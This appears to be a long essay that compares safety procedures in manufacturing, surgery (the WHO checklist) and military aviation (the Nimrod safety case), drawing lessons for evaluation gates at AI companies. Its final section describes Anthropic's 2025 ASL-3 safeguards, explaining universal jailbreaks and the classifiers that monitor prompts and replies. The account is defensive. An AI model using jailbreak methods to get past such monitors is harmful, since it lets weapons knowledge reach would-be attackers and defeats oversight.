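In *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* (2012), Adler revised the theory he had used at GCC, arguing that even helpful bureaucracy usually feels coercive too. He challenged the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage", in which people gain efficiency but become alienated, and used an unconventional reading of Marx to explain people's mixed feelings about bureaucracy.

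The GCC interviews, which he had also interpreted using Marx, help explain the argument. A company has to produce something useful and make a profit, and the same procedure serves both aims. Writing down how the work is done helps the next developer, and it helped Program C train five new project managers quickly. It also makes individuals easier to replace. A manager at Program B said that a good process turned people into "widgets" and made a programmer's job easier to fill. Both effects come from writing down what people know, so no redesign of the forms could keep one without the other.

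Even a single rule therefore can't be reliably labeled "enabling" or "coercive" for a single employee. A deadline or a round of job cuts can shift the balance without any change to the rule. Program A shrank from more than 1,600 staff to about 450 in four years despite its celebrated process, and one manager there remarked on how little the process had done to protect jobs. At an AI company, testers' feelings about a procedure are weaker evidence than its effect on decisions.

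### Gates in product development

Product developers have long used something closer to an evaluation gate, the stage-gate system, in which managers divide a project into stages and decide at fixed points whether to continue it. Varnes (2005), in *Managing Product Innovation through Rules*, described this as the most common management tool for product development. It is less clear whether the system improves innovation. Schultz, Salomo and colleagues, in *How Formal Control Influences Decision‐Making Clarity and Innovation Performance*, called recent findings ambiguous.

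In *Management control in new product development*, Messner and Jørgensen (2009) followed development work at one manufacturer through interviews, observation and internal documents. A combination of controls helped the firm stay efficient while leaving people room to adapt. When the firm then introduced a new product strategy, employees tried to adjust the controls to their own needs. People at the firm weren't wholly satisfied with these adjustments, and Messner and Jørgensen suggested that senior managers may need to step in after a major change of strategy.

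Laine, Korhonen and Suomala (2020) found something similar in *The dynamics of repairing multi-project control practice*. They worked with a machinery manufacturer from 2009 to 2014 and drew on 130 documented meetings, workshops and other exchanges. Local managers could fix a failing control, sometimes only temporarily, and their efforts could start a company-wide repair if several levels of management committed to it. The researchers helped with the repairs, so they weren't neutral observers. Still, a similar division of labour is plausible at AI companies, where testers can fix a broken evaluation themselves but can't decide alone what a threshold should mean once models can do things its drafters never considered.

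*Accounting and strategising* (Jørgensen and Messner, 2010) found that people in a research-intensive company did not justify their actions on development projects only, or even mainly, by accounting information. A project may need a figure to pass a gate, but people still have to argue about what the figure means, as they do with a model's test scores.

Companies also modify the review gates in their formal processes. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, based on 72 engineering managers in the car industry, found that firms made these changes for efficiency and gave up little novelty in their products. That is a good result for a firm trying to launch a new car on time, but it doesn't show that a safety test can be dropped without harm.

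### Semiconductor engineers and film crews

In *Latitude or Latent Control* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 2018), Bechky and Chung compared two kinds of workplace where experts worked around the limits of formal plans. Bechky spent a year at a Silicon Valley maker of semiconductor equipment, which they call EquipCo. She also joined four film productions, from a rap video with a crew of 35 to a Hollywood film with a crew of 175 and a budget of more than $100 million.

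EquipCo coordinated its work through drawings. Engineers drew a machine, technicians built prototypes and corrected the drawings, and assemblers then had to "build to the print". But the drawings were often wrong, and most assemblers found them hard to understand and rarely looked at them. They learned by watching technicians or by copying a machine a technician had been building.

Engineers stretched the official process too. With a customer waiting, one planned to get formal approval for the parts list, which the company needed before it could order parts, and to keep the unfinished drawings inside her group under a preliminary stamp. She knew what each approval was for and which one could wait. On another occasion, an engineer and two technicians worked out how to mount a part whose position the drawing didn't give, and the engineer noted the change afterwards. The company's documentation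 system depended on this informal work, but the company did not acknowledge it, so the finished documents on their own gave a false idea of how the machines came to work.

Film studios openly left such matters to the crew. When a contractor failed to collect rubbish from Central Park, a location assistant paid a passing city sanitation crew $50 to take it, and the production accountant later found a form for the expense. But the studio could be strict about information it needed. When two people reported different counts of completed script pages, a studio vice-president offered to join a call to get the right number.

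Even this arrangement produced some ritual. During bad weather at an expensive skyscraper location, the cinematographer and a studio producer agreed to film a shot they expected not to match the rest of the footage, partly because the studio would be more willing to let them come back if they had visibly tried.

Crew members had mostly worked their way up through the same junior jobs and understood one another's work, whereas EquipCo's engineers often ignored assemblers' suggestions. AI companies probably have EquipCo's problem, since a release decision may draw on biologists, security specialists and lawyers who trained separately. Bechky and Chung, in *When Bureaucracy Is Actually Helpful, According to Research*, add that experts in both settings made the bureaucracy work partly to keep a sense of control over the tasks they cared about. People can therefore complete paperwork willingly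 as a way of keeping managers out of those tasks.

Managers who stamp out such workarounds can make the work worse. Bechky and Chung cite a 2016 study by Pine and Mazmanian of a hospital that introduced electronic health records and stopped overlooking small departures from official procedure. Doctors and nurses lost the informal coordination they had used to make up for gaps in the procedure, so the quality of their work fell and patients' lives were put in danger.

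## The surgical safety checklist and its uneven results

Hospital records cover deaths and complications, unlike the software firms' figures, so researchers can test whether a safety procedure protects patients. The best-measured example is the 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. Thousands of hospitals have since adopted it, some voluntarily with months of coaching and others because a government required it.

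### Three pauses in an operation

The surgical team stops three times to go through the checklist aloud. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists what the team has to cover and who has to speak.

| Pause | When | Who speaks | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia | At least a nurse and an anaesthetist | Identity, procedure and consent; allergies; breathing problems; likely blood loss |
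| Time out | Before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and procedure; antibiotics; what might go wrong |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | A nurse leads, and the surgeon and anaesthetist join in | Counts of needles and sponges; specimen labels; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

The checklist might work by catching omissions. Antibiotics prevent many infections if patients get them in the hour before the first cut, but staff often gave them on the ward, where delays were common. Three of the first hospitals to try the checklist started giving antibiotics in the operating room instead.

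The checklist might also work by getting people to talk, so that someone who notices a problem speaks up. Singer, Berry and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, quote a surgeon whose anaesthetist used to raise the screen between them to six feet and get through whole operations in silence. That became harder once the anaesthetist had to speak at the start. Singer and colleagues call items that get people talking "prompts" and factual items, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, "checks".

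### Eight hospitals, a province and a state

Three large studies measured patient outcomes and found very different results. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show roughly how much chance could have affected each figure.

| Setting | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
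| Ontario, 101 hospitals | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) |
| South Carolina, 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | – | – |
| South Carolina, 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% | – | – |

The pilot hospitals were in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, all within a year. Every hospital had a local researcher in charge, support from its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each local team where its care had fallen short, and the team then adapted the checklist to how its hospital worked. Deaths fell by almost half. The study gives no confidence intervals, but chance alone would rarely produce changes this large in deaths (P = 0.003) or complications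 (P < 0.001).

The researchers also tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. At one of the poorer hospitals, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Catching omissions could easily explain both changes. But at one of the richer hospitals, staff already took all six steps for 94 per cent of patients, and although that share did not change, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The conversations may have helped there, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist.

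Ontario's health ministry instead required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Nearly every hospital ran some kind of educational programme, but the province required no formal team training before reporting began.

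Deaths fell slightly, though chance could explain the drop, and complications barely changed. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The Ontario data are therefore compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth, but not with one close to the halving in the pilot. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but among 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five significant changes.

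In South Carolina, hospitals could choose whether to take part. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change* (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues) describes a twelve-part programme in which each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. The organisers offered webinars, teamwork training and on-site coaching. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), led by Alex Haynes, the first author of the pilot study, compared the 14 hospitals that had completed the programme by the end of 2013 with 44 that had not.

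Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell in the first group and rose slightly in the second. The difference between the two trends was 22 per cent (P = 0.002). The groups had followed similar trends before the programme started, which makes this study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison.

### Ticked boxes and spoken checks

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Such figures are common. CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL)* (2023) gives one hospital's rate as at least 97 per cent in every half-year from 2013 to 2019, and exactly 100 per cent for the 7,548 operations of 2016. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, doubted such numbers, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014).

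A hospital in Copenhagen had cameras and microphones in an operating room. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021 with the patients' electronic records. A nurse there ticks the boxes on a computer, the only place where the list appears.

| | Items ticked in the record | Items spoken aloud at the right time |
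|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 80% | 40% |
| Time out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign out | 92% | 57% |
| All three pauses | 89% (84–94) | 47% (43–50) |

So nearly half the ticks, at a minimum, were for items that nobody had said aloud at the right time. The teams did stop for the sign in and the time out at every operation, but the typical time out took about 40 seconds for eight items, and some people in the room carried on with other tasks. The teams skipped the sign out at nine operations, yet nurses recorded it at all but about three.

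These figures may miss some steps that were done well, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud. A nurse's silent check of the equipment, for example, wasn't counted. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, which if anything should have made them more careful. Not every nurse ticked everything. In 14 of the 45 records, most of the boxes for the anaesthetists' items were blank, perhaps because the nurse couldn't vouch for someone else's work.

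Other researchers have found the same pattern. Rennie and colleagues, also using video, studied 212 blood-vessel procedures in Belgium and found that teams completed fewer time-out items than they reported. Turley and Brindle (2026), who discuss the study in *Mining the Gap*, point out that the person reporting compliance usually belongs to the team and may feel pressure to report a good result. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in over 90 per cent of cases but varied widely in how much of it they finished. They did worst at the sign out, when the operation is over and people want to leave.

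Observers are also an imperfect standard. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, medical students and nurses recorded significantly different results for 10 of 11 items. A video that several people can replay is better evidence than one observer's notes, and both are better than a box ticked by a team member.

### What changed how teams used it

South Carolina's hospitals had more help than most, but their use of the checklist was still patchy. Of the 65 hospitals that performed surgery, 64 joined at least one activity, but only 23 finished what they considered the active period of the programme. Singer and colleagues analysed observations of 207 operations at ten of the hospitals. Teams completed all 12 observed items in 13 per cent of operations, and at least 80 per cent of the items in 47 per cent of operations. These figures may be too high,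 because the observers were assessing their own hospitals and gave suspiciously high marks for teamwork.

Teams completed the checks more often than the prompts for discussion. Confirming that a patient has had antibiotics is quicker than getting a surgeon to say what might go wrong. Teams completed more of the list when the surgeon visibly supported it and when they worked well together. Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the list, which is a problem because junior staff follow their example.

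Managers also seem to matter. South Carolina's programme leaders rated their own hospitals on six aspects of the work, and senior managers' involvement best distinguished the hospitals that reported the most improvement. The same people rated both involvement and improvement, which weakens the finding. But the leaders' ratings broadly agreed with what other staff said about use of the checklist at the 13 hospitals where Singer and colleagues could compare them. Only about a quarter of the leaders said staff could easily find time for such projects.

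An earlier study of five hospitals in Washington State, by some of the same researchers, found that success depended on whether leaders explained persuasively why to use the checklist and showed people how. That supports giving the reasons for a rule along with the rule. The evidence for letting staff adapt the list is weaker. Turley and Brindle argue that a team will stop supporting a list that doesn't suit its needs. Yet in Ontario the results did not depend on which version a hospital used, though only nine hospitals were known to have written their own. The Copenhagen department had also adapted its list, expanding it from 19 items to 28. Rewriting a list may do little unless the people who use it also change how they work.

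### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different patients. In the pilot, deaths fell most at the poorer hospitals, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. At the four richer ones they fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could be chance (P = 0.18). Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve because they resembled the richer group and 61 per cent of their operations were day cases, where deaths are rare.

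The pilot's design probably exaggerated the benefit as well. It had no comparison hospitals, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues got the same result whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the staff presumably knew about the study either way. Hospitals are also more likely to publish an improvement than a disappointing result. The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, but it covered nearly all surgery in the province, so nobody could select only the successes.

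Even so, at least some of the benefit appears real. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues wrote that no randomised trial had shown the checklist to work. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, has since reported fewer deaths and complications in randomised trials but mixed results in ordinary practice.

Short follow-up might explain some of Ontario's result. Its study covered the fourth to sixth months after adoption, while South Carolina's covered three years. Scotland's improvement also took years. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, an October 2024 review, includes a Scottish study of admissions from 2000 to 2014 that linked the checklist to a 37 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths. Deaths fell much faster while hospitals were introducing it than before, and patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement. But Infection Control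 Today reported that Scotland introduced the checklist alongside other surgical safety measures, so it's unclear how much the checklist contributed. Short follow-up also can't fully explain Ontario's result, because the pilot hospitals improved within months.

The weakness of the South Carolina study is that its hospitals selected themselves. A hospital that can finish a twelve-part programme probably has capable managers and staff willing to change, and it may have been making other improvements in the same years. The similar trends before the programme reduce this concern but don't eliminate it. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues compared early adopters with late ones and found no effect of enthusiasm, but adopting a checklist a few months early is a weak sign of enthusiasm.

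The explanation most relevant to safety frameworks is that some teams complete the checklist as a ritual. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's introduction, said after the South Carolina results that checklists won't reduce deaths if teams treat them as "just ticking a box", according to Medical Xpress (2017). Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. For those patients, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower than before the checklist was introduced. Patients whose teams completed only part of it did no better than before.

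The 77 per cent can't be taken at face value, because a team rushing to save a bleeding patient is more likely to skip the list, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the team completes it. Urbach and colleagues thought this selection probably explained much of the difference. Nobody watched the operations in Ontario either, so no one knows how often teams there completed the list without paying attention to it.

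On balance, the evidence supports a smaller benefit than the pilot suggested, most likely where hospitals train teams and hospital leaders take part. Researchers have documented well that some teams go through the checklist as a ritual, but they have not shown that this caused Ontario's result. Teams observed in South Carolina also skipped much of the checklist, so it may do some good even when people use it badly, or the training may have helped in ways that counting completed items doesn't measure.

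### A gate recorded as complete

In Copenhagen, the records correctly showed that every team had stopped before the first cut, but they were badly wrong about what the team had covered during the pause. An AI company can have the same problem with an evaluation gate. Its files may correctly show that testers ran the biology evaluation before release, but not whether they tried hard to draw out the model's abilities or whether the executive who signed had discussed the doubtful results with them. Skipping that discussion is probably the more common omission, as it is in surgery, because a conversation is easier to skip than a test and harder to check afterwards.

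A completion rate close to 100 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a gate works, especially when the people who must pass the gate also fill in the record. Publishing the rate, as Ontario did, gives them another reason to tick the box. It would be more useful for someone outside the team to examine a sample of decisions in detail, using the original test transcripts and discussion notes. The Copenhagen researchers needed only 45 operations to find a gap that did not appear in the hospital's own records.

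## The Nimrod safety case, approved on paper before a fatal crash

A safety case is much longer than a surgical checklist, but people can sign it with just as little attention. On 2 September 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for its Nimrod fleet, completed the year before, in which officials had rated the fatal fire hazard as tolerable. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

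### How the aircraft caught fire

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 entered service in 1969. Pipes carrying air at about 400 degrees ran through a compartment next to one of its fuel tanks. The manufacturers created the danger in three steps, fitting the original hot-air duct in about 1969, adding a second hot pipe for extra air conditioning in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. After that, fuel could overflow from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep into the compartment through the joints.

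Haddon-Cave thought this was the most likely source of the fuel, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely. The Military Aviation Authority, in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, therefore considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had broken. In that case, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. Mechanics looking for broken parts are unlikely to find a hazard like this, so someone had to examine how the working parts affected one another.

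### Who wrote the safety case and who signed it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every type of military aircraft, so that people would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before an accident. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, wrote the first two phases. The customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work began in 2001 and took about four years.

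BAE Systems was supposed to assess how serious and how likely each hazard was, find evidence that it was under control, and then close it. The company left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the hot duct beside the fuel tank, was both open and unclassified.

According to the review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained. The review also found that the project team signed without reading the reports carefully, and that QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting and later signed without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety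 Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team then had to assess the remaining hazards itself. It completed the entry for H73, the fatal hazard, but wrongly classified it as tolerable. Three organisations had taken part in the approval, yet nobody outside BAE Systems had properly checked its work.

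### Errors that the ground crew could have corrected

The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims in the safety case that did not match the aircraft.

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
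| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and a leak a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The reference to a fire suppression system that did not exist was probably the most harmful of these errors. The Military Aviation Authority notes that a reader who believes a fire would be put out has less reason to think hard about how one might start.

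The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base in Scotland, knew how they used the duct and how often fuel leaked. None of them took part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. Involving them, as Adler and Borys would have advised, could have saved lives.

The authors also missed the path the fuel probably took, although people had already seen fuel come out of the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

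### Why nobody looked harder

Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, so they saw their task as writing down what they thought they already knew. A long record is evidence of safety, but much of this one predated the permanent refuelling equipment, the heavy use of the late 1990s and the problems of old age. A fleet can also fly for decades before a rare combination of events occurs. Anthropic's reliance on experience with earlier models calls for similar caution, since a new model may differ from them in ways that affect safety.

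The people responsible also had reasons to finish quickly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners. The ministry was trying to cut the output costs of its logistics organisation by 20 per cent in five years while repeatedly reorganising it. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, a former senior RAF officer recalls that officers once had to stay on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 promotion depended on controlling a budget.

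The leader of the Nimrod project team had to deliver these savings while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan and keeping old aircraft in service because their replacement was late. He told the review that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of senior supervision above him. The team assigned a relatively junior person to manage the safety case. For all of them, discovering a serious hazard would have meant more cost and delay.

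An independent team had warned in 1998 that falling resources and rising demands could endanger the fleet. Its findings included low staffing, declining experience and poor morale. Its concerns were dismissed in the record of a ministry meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Rank-and-file staff at Kinloss repeated many of them to Haddon-Cave ten years later.

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaigner's website, argues that airworthiness began to decline before the post-1998 cuts that Haddon-Cave emphasised, and that he left out evidence of this. If so, the cuts explain less of the failure, but the safety case still contained errors and the reports still went unread.

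### Challenger and the acceptance of warning signs

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, so missing or careless paperwork does not explain the accident. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that it was within a safe margin, and managers accepted this conclusion at formal reviews. People then treated the accepted damage as normal when they judged the next flight, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in unusually cold weather, but they lacked the kind of data the procedures demanded, and their managers overruled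 them. Reading the Nimrod reports might have exposed the unfinished work, but NASA's reviewers had repeatedly seen the evidence of damage and had a documented reason to accept it.

### Paper safety and the proposed remedies

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had produced a culture of "paper safety" and had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors paid more attention to whether people had followed the process than to whether the argument was sound.

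Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A former railway inspector told him that auditors concentrated on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Another inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective".

According to Haddon-Cave, many safety case authors also set out to show that an aircraft was safe, and so collected reasons to think it was, when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. He proposed renaming the documents "risk cases". A risk case would give reasonable confirmation that risks stayed as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

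Haddon-Cave wanted these documents to be short, clear, easy to find and proportionate to the danger. Each type of aircraft would have a single risk case backed by one list of risks. The armed forces would write it, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, to concentrate on decisions about which risks to accept and where to spend money on reducing risk.

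These are good remedies for the errors in the Nimrod case, but bringing the work in-house would not have been enough, because the ministry's own project team classified H73 as tolerable. The proposed role for frontline staff is more important, because they had both the relevant knowledge and the strongest personal interest in getting the answer right.

### What British military practice changed

The government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 as a result of the review, according to *The Military Aviation Authority*, another page by the same critic. The Authority regulates military flying and audits the organisations involved. Designated "duty holders" must identify the risks to life on the aircraft they are responsible for and show that those risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

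*Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) explains how to look for dangers that arise from where two systems sit relative to each other, such as a hot duct next to a fuel tank. The authority's manual also gives the operator the main responsibility for a safety case and describes the Nimrod's errors in detail.

The authority did not adopt everything Haddon-Cave proposed. It kept the name "safety case" and still defines one as a compelling argument that a system is safe, which is close to the wording he wanted to replace. Its auditors found that people still poorly understood how to develop and use a safety case. Many of the documents contained evidence but no clear argument connecting it to the conclusion.

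The authority then commissioned research, which reported in October 2016, and revised its rules in response. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives guidance on developing a safety case and covers its periodic review. These changes in responsibility and supervision are real, but the audits suggest that an organisation can learn the general lesson of a disaster and still struggle to write a useful safety case.

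### Is the method at fault?

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is the best-known critique of safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that people who write safety cases look for evidence to support a conclusion they already hold, and that reviewers have the same bias. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that safety cases would therefore be less effective than prescriptive rules based on experience, unless someone found a way to counter the bias. She also thinks regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge a different argument for each system. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

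Haddon-Cave disagrees with the conclusion and calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Many engineers who defend safety cases also attribute the Nimrod failure to poor execution. *DesCert* (2022) notes that the rules stated the aims of safety cases clearly but gave little practical guidance on building one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that companies always write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a serious concern.

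*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a way to reduce the bias. People writing a safety case would search systematically for reasons their argument might be wrong and record how they dealt with each one. They could also build a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe. A countercase for the Nimrod would have required someone to work out how the aircraft might catch fire. Outside reviewers are also a good defence against the bias, but they usually arrive late and only occasionally.

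Accident records don't settle the dispute over safety cases. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, a claim Wilkinson calls "bold" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, counters that major accidents in the North Sea stopped recurring after Britain introduced safety cases there. Britain did so after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. But offshore drilling is inherently more dangerous than most work, and the North Sea industry also got a new safety regulator after Piper Alpha. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the evidence of benefit inconclusive, and Habli and colleagues note that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities are worth their cost either.

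Defenders of safety cases are right to blame poor execution for the Nimrod case, since any competent reader could have found the gaps. That explanation is less convincing in general, because Cullen and Haddon-Cave heard the same complaints about railways and military aircraft several years apart, which suggests that the method makes some kinds of bad work easy. If defenders blame every failure on execution, they also rule out any accident as evidence against safety cases.

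### Which failures a better document could have prevented

The crews at Kinloss would very probably have corrected the false claims about fire suppression and the use of the duct if they had been given a shorter document to check. A front page listing every open hazard would have made it much harder for BAE Systems to hide the unfinished work, and anyone who signed would have known about the hazards. *DesCert* adds that the safety case drew attention away from a simple requirement, that fuel and a source of ignition must not meet outside the engine's combustion chamber. Authors who started from this requirement would have had to check every place where a hot pipe ran near fuel.

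The ministry needed an adviser that had to record which evidence it had examined and what it had found, and that could refuse to sign without harming its own interests. Better writing could not have made QinetiQ read the reports. A better format could not have removed the pressure to save money or the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. People with that belief can fill in a good form badly, as the project team did when it rated H73 as tolerable.

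A safety case should also be written early enough to affect the design. Kelly warned about the "apologetic safety case", in which authors discover a problem after the design is fixed and explain it away because a redesign would cost too much. OpenAI's 2026 plan to make its safety argument before continuing a training run is sensible for this reason. The Nimrod safety case was started three decades too late to influence the original design. Even if it had described the hazard perfectly, someone in authority would still have had to restrict or modify an aircraft that British forces were relying on in two wars.

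## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards against weapons misuse

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never applied to a model before. It activated them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon was low. This is the clearest claim so far that a frontier safety framework changed what a company built. Most of the inside detail comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023. He started advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025.

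### What the policy required

Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers had to imagine an attacker with funding and up to a year, and compare what that person could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

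The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold or else treat it as though it had crossed. In that case, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Standard and check that the model didn't need the level above. For deployment, the standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. For security, it required strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights.

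The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer signed off, as they do now, but had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. If the company couldn't meet the standard, it could use simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the threshold for stronger protections but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. The company therefore decided in advance to give its next top model those protections, whether or not it reached the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.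 Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 protections, so the test results did affect how it treated each model.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described the step as a precaution that the company might reverse if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the results of a large laboratory trial were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky said at the time that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A policy that required safeguards only after proof of danger would probably not have required any for Opus 4.

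### How Anthropic built the classifiers

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get round this with a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that makes it comply. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. When Anthropic wrote its standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. The company expected a would-be weapons maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focused on making universal jailbreaks much harder to find.

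Anthropic's main tool was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read both the user's messages and the main model's replies and block dangerous material as it appears. Researchers first described which uses were prohibited, which were allowed but close to prohibited ones, and which were clearly harmless. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

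Karnofsky believes that researchers prioritized this work largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Earlier documents partly support this. In October 2024, seven months before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards. The plans included four measures that were also in the system it launched: real-time classifiers, slower but more thorough monitoring, special access for vetted customers, and rapid repairs after a jailbreak.

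Researchers were also free to choose their methods, because that same month Anthropic had replaced its list of specific ASL-3 measures with a description of the result it wanted. They could try a new technique without a policy change, but the company still couldn't release a model above the threshold until it had adequate protections.

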